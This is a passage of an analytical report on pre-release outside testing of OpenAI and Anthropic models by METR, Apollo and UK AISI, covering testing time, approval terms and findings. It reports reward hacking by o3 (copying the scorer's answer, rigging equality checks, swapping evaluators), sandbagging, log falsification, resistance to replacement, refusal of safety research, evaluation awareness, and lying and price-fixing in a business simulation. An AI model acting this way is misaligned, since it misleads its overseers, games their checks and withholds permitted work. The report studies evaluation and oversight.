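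The US and UK institutes also had early access. The US institute tested cyber and biological capabilities. The UK institute tested those as well as chemical capabilities, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. OpenAI mentioned this testing in its section on outside assessments but gave no results there from either institute.

### METR's report and OpenAI's summary compared

OpenAI labelled its account of METR's work as its own summary and linked to METR's full report. The table compares the two.

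| Point | METR | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the work | "Only three weeks" | 15 days |
| Version tested | An earlier version of o3 | Earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini |
| Scaffolds | Simple ones | Not described |
| Effect of more elicitation | Higher scores expected | A general remark that allowing for elicitation gaps may be important |
| o3's time horizon | About 1.5 hours | About 1 hour and 30 minutes |
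| Share of attempts with reward hacking | 1–2%, according to The Decoder | Roughly 1%, with 5 of 24 runs on the kernel task |
| RE-Bench | o3 behind some other models on five tasks | The kernel task, as an example of cheating |

OpenAI's card described the most awkward finding, the cheating, in some detail. It explained how one of the hacks worked and repeated METR's warning that tests of outputs might miss sandbagging. The two accounts differ mainly on elicitation. The card gave o3's horizon as about 90 minutes, but METR also reported that it had reached this figure with simple tools and expected to be able to beat it. That difference is important for anyone who wants to know how capable the model might be when used by determined people, and OpenAI's general remark about elicitation gaps does not make up for it.

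### The press dispute and OpenAI's reply

On April 11, five days before o3's release, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, and the cut affected OpenAI's own staff as well as outside groups. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also covered the story. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that some evaluators had less than a week, and quoted a current tester who said that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less".

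According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing raises safety concerns* (2025), testers had six months with GPT-4 and discovered some worrying capabilities only after two months. If that is right, a test of two or three weeks would have missed them, unless testers had since learned to find such capabilities faster.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported two further complaints. The first was that OpenAI had committed to fine-tune models to test whether they could help with, for example, biological weapons, but had done this only with older and less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini gave such a result only for GPT-4o. The second came from a former technical employee, who criticised testing checkpoints instead of the final model.

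OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made its work more efficient. It added that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not say in any of these answers how many days any group of testers had received, but the card, published the following week, listed 15 days for METR.

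METR wrote in its report that it had relatively little time to test o3, and this became part of the same dispute after TechCrunch covered it.

### Whether the evidence shows a rushed test

The dispute mixed up two comparisons. GPT-4's six-month testing window was much longer than any that testers got in 2025, but METR's own earlier windows were not. miclchen lists the following windows for METR.

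| Model | Release | METR's time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 12 days |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Most of the work in about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days or three weeks |

By either count, METR had longer with o3 than with any of these models. The *Financial Times* story may still be accurate, since its sources could have belonged to other groups with less time, and its main comparison was with GPT-4. That comparison is imperfect because OpenAI brought in outside experts to probe GPT-4 by hand over several months in 2022 and 2023, while METR's tests of o3 were largely automated and so needed less time.

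The evidence therefore supports the claim that three weeks was too short for METR to say how capable o3 was at its best, but not the claim that OpenAI cut METR's time. After its standard measurement, METR had perhaps a week left to try new scaffolds, test the newer checkpoints and read transcripts. The EU's code of practice later treated 20 business days as appropriate for most such tests. Three weeks contain 15 working days, three quarters of that, and 15 calendar days contain at most 11.

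METR was candid about a real limit when it wrote "only." Calling the test "rushed" is fair in the sense that METR had to publish before it had finished finding out what o3 would do. The best evidence is that METR kept studying the model after its release and found that cheating was far more common on some tasks than OpenAI's summary had suggested.

### METR's follow-up on reward hacking, June 2025

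METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* gave a fuller account. Its numbers come from the earlier version of o3 that METR had tested before release, but METR had since seen similar results on the released version, so for this behaviour, at least, the earlier version was a good guide.

METR now reported results separately for its two sets of tasks. On HCAST, the larger set, mostly software tasks, o3 hacked the reward in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench the rate was more than 43 times higher, or over 30%, and o3 cheated in every run of one task. An overall figure such as "roughly 1%" therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. In a hypothetical test with 95 HCAST runs and 5 RE-Bench runs, the overall rate would be about 2%, and the 5 RE-Bench runs would account for about 70% of the cheating. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function,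 which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the idea. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different scaffolds.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and METR compared the program's output with a known correct answer. Instead, o3 searched the memory of the running test for the answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the step that would have measured the real running time. In another case, it redefined "equal" so that the check of its answer always succeeded. In a programming contest task, it replaced the evaluator with one that always awarded a perfect score.

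METR used two methods to find runs with cheating. On RE-Bench, it looked for improbably high scores, and when it found cheating, it read every run of that type of task. Cheating does not stand out on HCAST, where scores cannot exceed 1, so METR had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones. People reviewed every run that either method flagged.

To see how much each method missed, METR tried both on older RE-Bench runs by the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both found the same two cases. The model reading transcripts found two more, and the search for high scores found one more, which makes five in all. If the methods miss cases independently of each other, a standard estimate of the true total multiplies the number each one found and divides by the number they share:

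$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{3 \times 4}{2} = 6$$

On this estimate, the model reading transcripts caught four of six cases. If it did equally well on o3's HCAST runs, the true rate would be about 1% rather than 0.7%. The sample is very small, and cases that are hard for one method to detect may be hard for both, which would make the true rate higher. METR warned that its count might be a significant underestimate.

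METR also tested whether o3 knew it was cheating. After o3 planned to copy the reference answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, it consistently considered its shortcuts acceptable. METR then added instructions to a different task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference, and it planned a hack in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 attempts. METR acknowledged that the model could probably tell the scenario was contrived, and so might behave differently if it believed something was at stake. METR knew of only one case in which human workers, whom it paid more for better scores, had cheated in this way.

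METR said that the cheating it saw was fairly harmless, because o3 described openly what it was doing and its shortcuts usually produced code that obviously failed. It was more worried that developers would respond by punishing a model whenever a monitor caught it cheating, which may teach the model to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. METR preferred that developers fix the flaw in the scoring code. It had seen similar behaviour in o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and did not consider the problem specific to one company. Its impression was that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models, but it had not measured the rate across models.

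The report also describes a new kind of access. METR wrote a classifier that estimates how likely a reasoning trace is to contain reward hacking, and sent it to OpenAI. OpenAI ran it on the traces from 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3, then gave METR the 15 that scored highest and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR found that the flagged traces did contain reasoning about hacking, in terse and often broken English.

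This let OpenAI keep nearly all the traces private while METR checked a sample. The check is good evidence that the classifier's top results were real, but much weaker evidence about what the classifier overlooked. As with GPT-4o's ten failed trials in 2024, even ten clean traces in the random sample would rule out only rates of overlooked cases above about 26% among the other 2,737.

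## More information and more company control with GPT-5, August to November 2025

OpenAI gave METR a first checkpoint of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and METR sent back preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7, and METR published its report the same day. Among the recent models miclchen lists, GPT-5 had the longest documented access window. METR's work took three weeks, about as long as its tests of o3 in April.

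The larger change was that OpenAI gave METR more information. With o3, METR had worked mainly from the model's outputs and later saw 25 reasoning traces that OpenAI shared. With GPT-5, METR could read the traces itself in some tests, and OpenAI answered a list of questions about how it had trained and tested the model. Because METR held confidential information, OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication.

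### What METR tested

GPT-5 combines a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. METR tested the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, but its report didn't make this clear. When a reader asked about it on LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR agreed that METR should have specified the model and pointed to OpenAI's system card, which was clearer.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, replicate itself and survive without human help, seriously mislead researchers about its abilities, or sabotage AI development. METR expected these conclusions to hold after one more improvement as large as the step from o3 to GPT-5.

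That last conclusion follows from METR's earlier argument against relying on tests just before release. METR pointed out that if it had found a serious risk in July, the best time to act would already have passed. A conclusion with a margin also covers the next model, while the developer can still change its plans.

METR ran a monitor built on o4-mini over 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in the traces. Its staff then read some of the traces by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being in a test and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on, though in others it guessed the wrong test or the wrong organisation. METR acknowledged that it had taken no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging. METR thought that GPT-5 could not have faked its results without leaving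 signs, unless its abilities had jumped without anyone noticing.

### The assurance checklist

METR could not rule out such a jump from the tests alone, so it asked OpenAI questions. OpenAI summarized some of its answers in the card. The table pairs each of these with the explanation for a low score that it would rule out.

| What METR needed to assume | OpenAI's answers, in summary | What the answers would exclude |
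|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no reason to hide information or mislead the tests | OpenAI had not suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces | The model held back, and its traces looked clean because it had learned to hide its reasoning |
| Its ability to sandbag or sabotage had not jumped | METR's results fitted the growth in effective training compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods), and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the traces harder to monitor than METR assumed | The model had become much better at deception than o3 |
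| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that contradicted the core results, and of no technique or tool that drastically improved performance | METR's setup drew out far less ability than OpenAI's own |

The traces are hard to interpret without the developer's answers, because clean traces are weak evidence if the developer has trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of them, and only the developer knows whether it has. METR said in the card that the background information gave it much more confidence than it had in earlier pre-release tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the evaluation "a big step forward" and added that the approach would need considerable work as models improved.

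OpenAI denied only "direct" training pressure on the traces, which leaves open indirect pressure, for example from rewarding final answers that a model reaches by reasoning in a certain style. It said it knew of no technique that "drastically" improved performance, which doesn't rule out several that improved it moderately. The answers could also be honest and still wrong, since most of them report only what OpenAI's staff knew.

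On April 24, 2026, OpenAI added some support for one answer to the card, in a new section with tests of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's traces. GPT-5's traces were easier to monitor than o3's, and GPT-5, like o3, was poor at controlling its reasoning when users told it to. These are OpenAI's own measurements, published more than eight months after METR relied on the answer.

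### The time horizon at release and in January 2026

At release, METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes (95% confidence interval 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes), compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. The card describes the result as consistent with the long-term trend, while Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend" in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. GPT-5 was released 113 days after o3, which implies a doubling time of a little over six months, compared with METR's long-term figure of seven.

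METR (2026) measured GPT-5 again in January with 228 tasks instead of 170, including more than twice as many that take people eight hours or longer. The estimate rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, the largest increase in METR's comparison. METR attributed such changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance, and the new figure lies within the old confidence interval. The estimate for o3 also rose, to 121 minutes, and the doubling time between the two models fell to about four and a half months. METR corrected its curve-fitting in March 2026, after producing these figures, so GPT-5's current estimate may be somewhat lower.

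The revision considerably narrowed the margin in METR's August conclusion. On the figures published at release, another advance as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5 would have produced a horizon of about 3 hours 22 minutes, and METR later measured GPT-5 itself slightly above that. Because the two scales differ, the later measurement does not mean that GPT-5 had already made that next advance. It also does not overturn the conclusion, because by November METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for the dangers it was studying.

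### OpenAI's approval of METR's text

METR included a "Note on independence" in its GPT-5 report and again in its November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where it explained that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams "required review and approval of this post". OpenAI did not mention this approval in the GPT-5 card's section on METR.

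METR describes its understanding of the terms in a footnote to the November note. It considered it reasonable for a developer to check that a report does not reveal the developer's secrets. It informally understood that OpenAI would look for confidential material and would not rule on conclusions about risk. METR made no changes to its conclusions, takeaways or tone, and it could freely publish anything that depended only on access now open to the public. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

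On LessWrong, Sato listed what METR had redacted from the GPT-5 report: further details and specific language from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about the interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on August 1. He wrote that none of these redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

Anyone with the tasks and the money can check the time horizon, because the model is public. The card also gives some indirect support to Sato's statement. It includes METR's remarks that its tests came too late for the most useful precautions and that it lacked rigorous countermeasures, which shows that OpenAI was willing to print criticism.

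The checklist is the hardest part to check, and METR's confidence depended heavily on it. Readers have only a summary of the answers, so they cannot tell whether it omits qualifications in the full wording. They also have to trust that the short trace extracts METR chose are representative. The missing context about the interim report might have shown whether METR's view changed between August 1 and August 7. Nobody outside METR and OpenAI has publicly compared the text before and after the review.

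METR had reached reassuring conclusions, so OpenAI had little reason to interfere with them. The review of the GPT-5 report is therefore little evidence of how OpenAI would treat a report that found its model dangerous. That question became more pressing with the redactions in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack in 2026.

### Apollo's second look at its own results

Apollo Research also tested GPT-5 before release, with limited access to its reasoning. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card that Apollo had run more than 4,600 samples across 26 evaluations designed to tempt the model into deception. GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of the samples and o3 in about 8%. Apollo then published its own post, *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, with different numbers and a different interpretation of one result.

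| Measure | OpenAI's card | Apollo's post |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, GPT-5 | About 4% | 2.46% |
| Covert actions, o3 | 8% | 5.12% |
| Covert actions, helpful-only GPT-5 | 28% | 28.36% |
| Runs in which GPT-5 showed awareness of a test | Regular, measured with earlier definitions | 48% reasoned about grading, 14% recognised a test of alignment |
| Relation between awareness and honesty | Some evidence that GPT-5 behaves better when it suspects a test | No clear evidence of this |

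Apollo attributed the lower rates to a stricter definition of deception in one environment, an impossible coding task, where GPT-5's rate fell from 57% to 2.1%. Averaged over the 24 environments in the post, that change would lower GPT-5's rate by about 2.3 percentage points, but the published averages differ by only 1.5, so they evidently cover slightly different tests. In both documents, GPT-5 deceives about half as often as o3.

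The interpretation that changed was about evaluation awareness. Apollo had found that in runs where GPT-5 deceived, it was less likely to have recognised that it was being tested. The system card presents this as evidence that the model partly adjusts its behaviour to whether it thinks it is being tested. When Apollo repeated the analysis with better grading prompts, it found that the link came from differences between environments.

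A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model recognises one test in 90% of runs and deceives in 1%, and recognises another in 5% of runs and deceives in 20%. Suppose also that recognition makes no difference to deception within each test. With 1,000 runs of each, the model recognises the test in about 48% of all runs but in only 9% of the deceptive ones, because most of the deception happens in the test it seldom recognises. Pooling the runs would therefore wrongly suggest that recognition makes the model honest.

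Apollo's pooled correlation was also tiny, at −0.051 over 3,110 samples, so awareness accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in deception. Apollo found no significant link within most environments. In one environment, which tested secret rule-breaking, the model broke the rule more often when it recognised the test, because it also reasoned longer about the ethical conflict in those runs. Apollo withdrew its claim that the correlation was clear evidence, but it still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than in use. OpenAI revised the card in April 2026 to add the section on traces and left Apollo's original interpretation in place.

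The post also gives a comparison that OpenAI's written description of the same test omits. In Log Falsification, the model must report measurements to an auditor, and honest figures may lead regulators to close the organisation. With an ordinary goal in its instructions, GPT-5 reported false values in 3% of runs and o3 in none. When Apollo added that nothing except the goal mattered, the rates were 21% and 1%. GPT-5 was the more deceptive model on this test, although its average was lower. In one run, GPT-5 had to report a refrigerator's temperature, and it invented a backup refrigerator and made up a temperature for that instead.

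### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025

METR's next evaluation for OpenAI covered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming tasks. METR had two weeks, and its report includes a day-by-day timeline. It received an early checkpoint on November 4 and access to reasoning traces on November 5, without a guarantee that OpenAI would not store the test data. A second checkpoint followed on November 7. OpenAI answered the most important checklist questions on November 10 and confirmed on November 11 that the second checkpoint was final. On November 12, it warned METR that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests.

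METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report for review on November 14 and published the final one on November 19. It collected all its main results after the warning, which left two days before the preliminary report was due and at most a week before publication. That is much less than the two weeks the evaluation took overall.

METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Two of METR's choices lowered the estimate. It scored 14 runs with reward hacking as failures, and counting them as successes would have given about 3 hours 48 minutes. It also kept seven tasks it had identified as faulty, and dropping them would have given 3 hours 28 minutes. Both changes together gave 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. With OpenAI's own Codex scaffold instead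 of METR's, the estimated horizon was under an hour.

METR then estimated how far OpenAI's models might progress in six months by extending the past growth trend, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had been using a similar model internally 60 days earlier. In the most pessimistic projections, models would by April 2026 complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled programmer 13 hours 25 minutes. METR set its upper bound at 20 hours. It argued that agents at that level would still fail at least half of longer tasks, and would do worse in real work, which is messier than tests. METR therefore considered a tenfold acceleration of AI research, or rogue replication, unlikely over that period, but warned that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend.

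The day before, in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI had made a compatible judgement, placing the model below its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

In the November checklist, OpenAI added that it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. In August, OpenAI had said that it knew of no techniques or internal tools that drastically improved performance. In November, it said instead that it had shared any such techniques with METR, which leaves open the possibility that some existed.

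METR also relied on confidential information from OpenAI for its 20-hour bound, and readers don't know what that information was. METR wrote that it had not independently verified any of OpenAI's answers and assumed that they were true. Its conclusion of low risk therefore depends partly on those answers being true, as METR plainly stated.

METR had 81 transcripts from two checkpoints, compared with 789 runs in the summer. Only 31 of them came from RE-Bench, which counts towards the time horizon. In an earlier test, METR's monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If it does as well on real ones, 31 clean transcripts rule out only sandbagging rates above about 12%, with 95% confidence.

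The November evaluation was also narrower. With GPT-5, METR had examined whether the model could sabotage work at the company that built it. METR left this question out in November because a convincing answer might need much deeper cooperation with the developer. It had begun reviewing companies' own risk reports that autumn for the same reason.

### OpenAI's account of its terms

On November 19, the day METR published its report, OpenAI described how it works with outside evaluators in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It commissions independent evaluations, in which groups such as METR, Apollo and SecureBio apply their own methods. It also asks outsiders to review its methods when a test is too expensive to repeat. For example, OpenAI retrained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it, and had outside reviewers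 check that work over several weeks. It published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others. OpenAI also has specialists try its models on problems from their own field. For GPT-5, biologists worked through their own scenarios with a helpful-only version and rated how much it would help an expert compared with a novice.

SecureBio's results from its agent and long-form tests of GPT-5 also come from the helpful-only version, because the ordinary version refused every prompt.

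OpenAI offers every outside assessor payment, as money or as free or cheaper use of its models, though some decline it. Payment doesn't depend on the results, but assessors still have a reason to please OpenAI because they need its invitation to test its next model. This includes those who, like METR, take no money. OpenAI wrote that outside assessments help inform its release decisions, but it gave no example of one that had delayed or stopped a release.

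Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It named METR's GPT-5 report among those that had gone through this review. METR described only an informal understanding about confidential material, which is narrower than a review that also covers accuracy. An accuracy review can catch real mistakes, but a developer can also use it to dispute a statement about risk, and the assessor needs the developer's approval to publish.

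OpenAI appended contract extracts that it called illustrative, so METR's agreement may differ. Under these extracts, assessors may publish non-commercial research if OpenAI approves it in writing beforehand. Unreleased models, their outputs and any findings from testing them are confidential. Unreleased models include every version and snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date, so results from an early checkpoint can stay confidential after the final model is released. In METR's November report, three of the five attempts at each of its two longest tasks came from such a checkpoint.

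The agreement's terms are confidential under the same extracts, and an assessor bound by them would need OpenAI's permission to describe them to readers, as METR's note does in outline. METR (2026) printed the same note at the head of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol the following June, so OpenAI's approval was still a condition of publication.

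## Tests of a week or less and one declined assessment, September 2025 to February 2026

Between September 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic released three Claude models after outside tests that lasted about a week or less. METR had written its own report on GPT-5, but evaluators described their tests of Claude mainly in short statements for Anthropic's system cards. In the last of these system cards, Apollo Research explained why it would not assess the model.

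The table shows how much time each evaluator had. The figures come from Anthropic's cards and match the list miclchen compiled, except for Apollo's work on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's section on outside testing gives no dates for that work, and Charnock and colleagues put its length at less than a week.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | UK AISI | Access from September 22 |
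| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | Apollo | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from November 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | US centre (CAISI) | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | US centre (CAISI) | One week each for biology and hacking |
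| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | Apollo | Checkpoints on January 24 and 26, no assessment |

All of these fall short of the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

UK AISI had at most five working days between receiving a checkpoint and the model's release. Anthropic wrote in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* that UK AISI and Apollo had sent their first findings "on fairly short notice".

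UK AISI tested how Sonnet 4.5 behaved when it learned that another model would replace it. It acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1. When it did resist, it usually gave reasons other than self-preservation, such as doubts about whether the replacement was legitimate, and it often pointed out its conflict of interest. UK AISI warned that only the comparison between models was meaningful, because it had designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour. It had based them partly on an early version of Anthropic's auditing tool and on a scenario Anthropic had published. Using the developer's tools makes a one-week test feasible, but the test may then miss the same problems as the developer's tests.

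Apollo found no strategic deception by Sonnet 4.5, while comparison models deceived in up to 12% of cases on some tasks. Apollo also found that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose when there were hints that a high score would lead its developers to train away the ability.

Both evaluators found that the model often recognised their tests. It commented on being in an evaluation in 16.6% of UK AISI's scenarios, versus 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo counted unambiguous references to a test in 58% of cases, versus 22% for Opus 4.1. In at least some of Apollo's tests, the model was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed strong awareness of the test, so Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the absence of deception.

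### Claude Opus 4.5

UK AISI tested whether Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research when working inside an AI company. It reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model that the tests lasted eight days. These were probably calendar days, six of them working days, because eight working days would have ended on the day of release.

Since September, UK AISI had made its tests more realistic by building a new scaffold on Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, in which one AI model probes another. On harmless tasks, models had difficulty distinguishing the resulting transcripts from records of real work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

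UK AISI found no sabotage by Opus 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5, but both models often refused to do the research, and those runs could not test whether they would sabotage it. In February, UK AISI put the refusal rate on safety research tasks at 60% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. If the rate in November was similar, only about 40 of every 100 runs tested for sabotage. Finding no sabotage in 40 runs rules out only rates above about 7%, compared with 3% for 100 runs.

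The US centre tested whether Opus 4.5 could suggest accurate laboratory protocols and new ideas for biological threats. Anthropic described this work in two sentences and gave no result. The card has no section on Apollo, and readers cannot tell whether Anthropic did not ask Apollo for an assessment, Apollo declined, or there was no time.

UK AISI published its own account in April 2026, more than four months after the release. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that Opus 4.1 refused far less often than either newer model, and that the newer models refused much more often when a task had a safety purpose than when it had a general research purpose. The November statement in the card included neither finding.

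### Claude Opus 4.6

UK AISI had three working days with an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the institute again found no sabotage of safety research. Refusals fell to 26%, and the model often completed a task while stating that it disapproved of the research.

Anthropic had worked on the refusals because of UK AISI's earlier tests. Its own staff had not reported them as an obstacle, except that they occasionally had to reword a request. Anthropic reproduced the problem and reduced the refusal rate on its own test from about 60% to 14%. Of the outside findings on these three models, this one had the clearest effect on a later release.

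UK AISI's results on evaluation awareness were less reassuring, because Opus 4.6 was better than two older models at recognising tests but less likely to mention them. It mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Asked which of two conversations was the evaluation, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 72% for Opus 4.5. Guessing would give 50%. Shown a single test conversation, Opus 4.6 identified it as a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 15% for Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

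During its week of hacking tests, the US centre ran hundreds of challenges and assessed how much the model helped specialists with real tasks. The work uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software, which the centre planned to report to the software's maintainers. Anthropic again reported that a one-week biology test had taken place but did not give the results.

### Why Apollo gave no assessment

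Apollo received one early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, and another on Monday, January 26, ten days before the release. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it tested for less than the time left before launch.

In preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but the model frequently said that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it decided not to provide a formal assessment. It asks readers not to count the testing as evidence "for or against" the model's alignment.

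Apollo had faced a similar problem with Sonnet 4.5 in September and published its preliminary findings with a warning, but anyone could quote the figure showing no deception without the warning. Apollo declined to give an assessment in February, so there was no reassuring figure to quote.

Apollo did not describe the experiments it had in mind. More runs of the same tests would not have helped, because the model would have recognised those too. Apollo would have needed scenarios closer to real use and a way to check that the model could not tell the two apart, as UK AISI had tried to do in November. It could also have changed one suspicious detail at a time to see whether the model behaved differently.

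Anthropic introduced Apollo's statement by writing that the work "did not yield conclusive results" and said it remained interested in outside testing by Apollo and others. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that Anthropic treated the missing assessment as a procedural footnote when it should have been a warning. Anthropic did print the statement under its own heading, but it released the model anyway. A reader who sees only that the work was inconclusive could think that Apollo had finished its tests and found mixed results.

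Five days after the release, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. The report claims that Anthropic had found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals and lists "external testing" among the grounds. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) reproduces this claim. According to Apollo's own statement, its part of that testing cannot support the claim.

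### What good behaviour in a test can show

If a model behaves well when it recognises a test, its good behaviour says little about what it does elsewhere. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model never misbehaves in runs it recognises as tests, and that it recognises a share *a* of them. Only the other runs carry information, so *n* clean runs rule out only rates of misbehaviour in real use above about

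$$\frac{3}{n(1-a)}$$

With 300 clean runs and no recognition, the limit is 1%. If the model recognises 45.5% of the runs, the limit is 1.8%, and if it recognises 90%, the limit is 10%. As *a* approaches 1, the tests cannot rule anything out, no matter how many runs the evaluator adds.

An evaluator could discard the runs in which the model says that it is in a test. Anthropic pointed out in September that this works only if the model always says so. In UK AISI's tests of Opus 4.6, this would have removed only 2.3% of runs, even though the model could identify many of the conversations as tests when asked. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the question on its own, so the 45.5% is only a rough guide to *a*.

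The rate of such remarks also depends heavily on the test. While UK AISI was changing its scenarios, its recorded rate for Sonnet 4.5 was 16.6% in September, 26.5% without reasoning and 36.3% with reasoning in November, and 11.4% in February. Differences between tests may also explain why Apollo saw frequent remarks from Opus 4.6 when UK AISI, which had spent months making its own tests more realistic, saw few.

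Anthropic looked for patterns of activity inside Opus 4.6 that correspond to recognising a test, suppressed them and ran its tests again. It concluded that awareness of being tested may modestly reduce the model's concerning behaviour in tests, mainly its cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions. It expected that a much less aware version would still behave far better than Opus 4.1. Outside evaluators without similar access to the model's internals cannot repeat this work and must rely on Anthropic's account.

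Other evidence suggests that awareness of being tested does not fully explain Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. Anthropic reported that the model's behaviour in tests broadly agreed with its behaviour during early use by staff and outside customers, and that it voiced suspicion mostly in scenarios that a person would also find strange. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, a commentary on LessWrong, adds that the model improved in situations that could easily occur in real use, where it had no way of knowing that it was in a test. This is good evidence against the view that the model behaves well only when watched, but it is weaker for rare behaviour, which a short period of early use would probably miss as well.

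Later work suggests that unrealistic tests miss some bad behavior. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compared ordinary automated audits with more realistic ones on two later models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. In the ordinary audits, Sonnet 4.6 refused a bluntly harmful request at once and kept refusing. The realistic audits hid the harmful part in routine work and built up to it gradually, and the model often carried on even after its reasoning had flagged the problem. The number of transcripts that scored high for this kind of compliance rose from 4 to 19. For Opus 4.8, the number that scored high for misreporting during long tasks rose from 5 to 14. The realistic audits also used subtler persuasion, so the models' awareness of being tested may explain only part of the increase.

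Misbehaviour in a test is hard to interpret too, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may do things it would not do in reality. Andon Labs tested Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench 2, which measures ability by having a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model achieved the best result so far, but it also agreed on prices with competitors, lied to suppliers about exclusivity and lied to customers about refunds. UK AISI's sabotage tests did not cover this kind of dishonesty. Anthropic noted that the instructions told the model to do whatever it took to maximise profit, and it advised developers to be careful with such wording.

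### Statements inside a developer's card

In November 2024, the US and UK institutes themselves published their findings on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a NIST overview and a longer technical report. In February 2026, UK AISI's statement on Opus 4.6 took up less than two pages of a 213-page system card. It gave percentages but not the number of runs, sample transcripts or a full description of the tasks, so readers could compare models but could not work out how uncertain each figure was.

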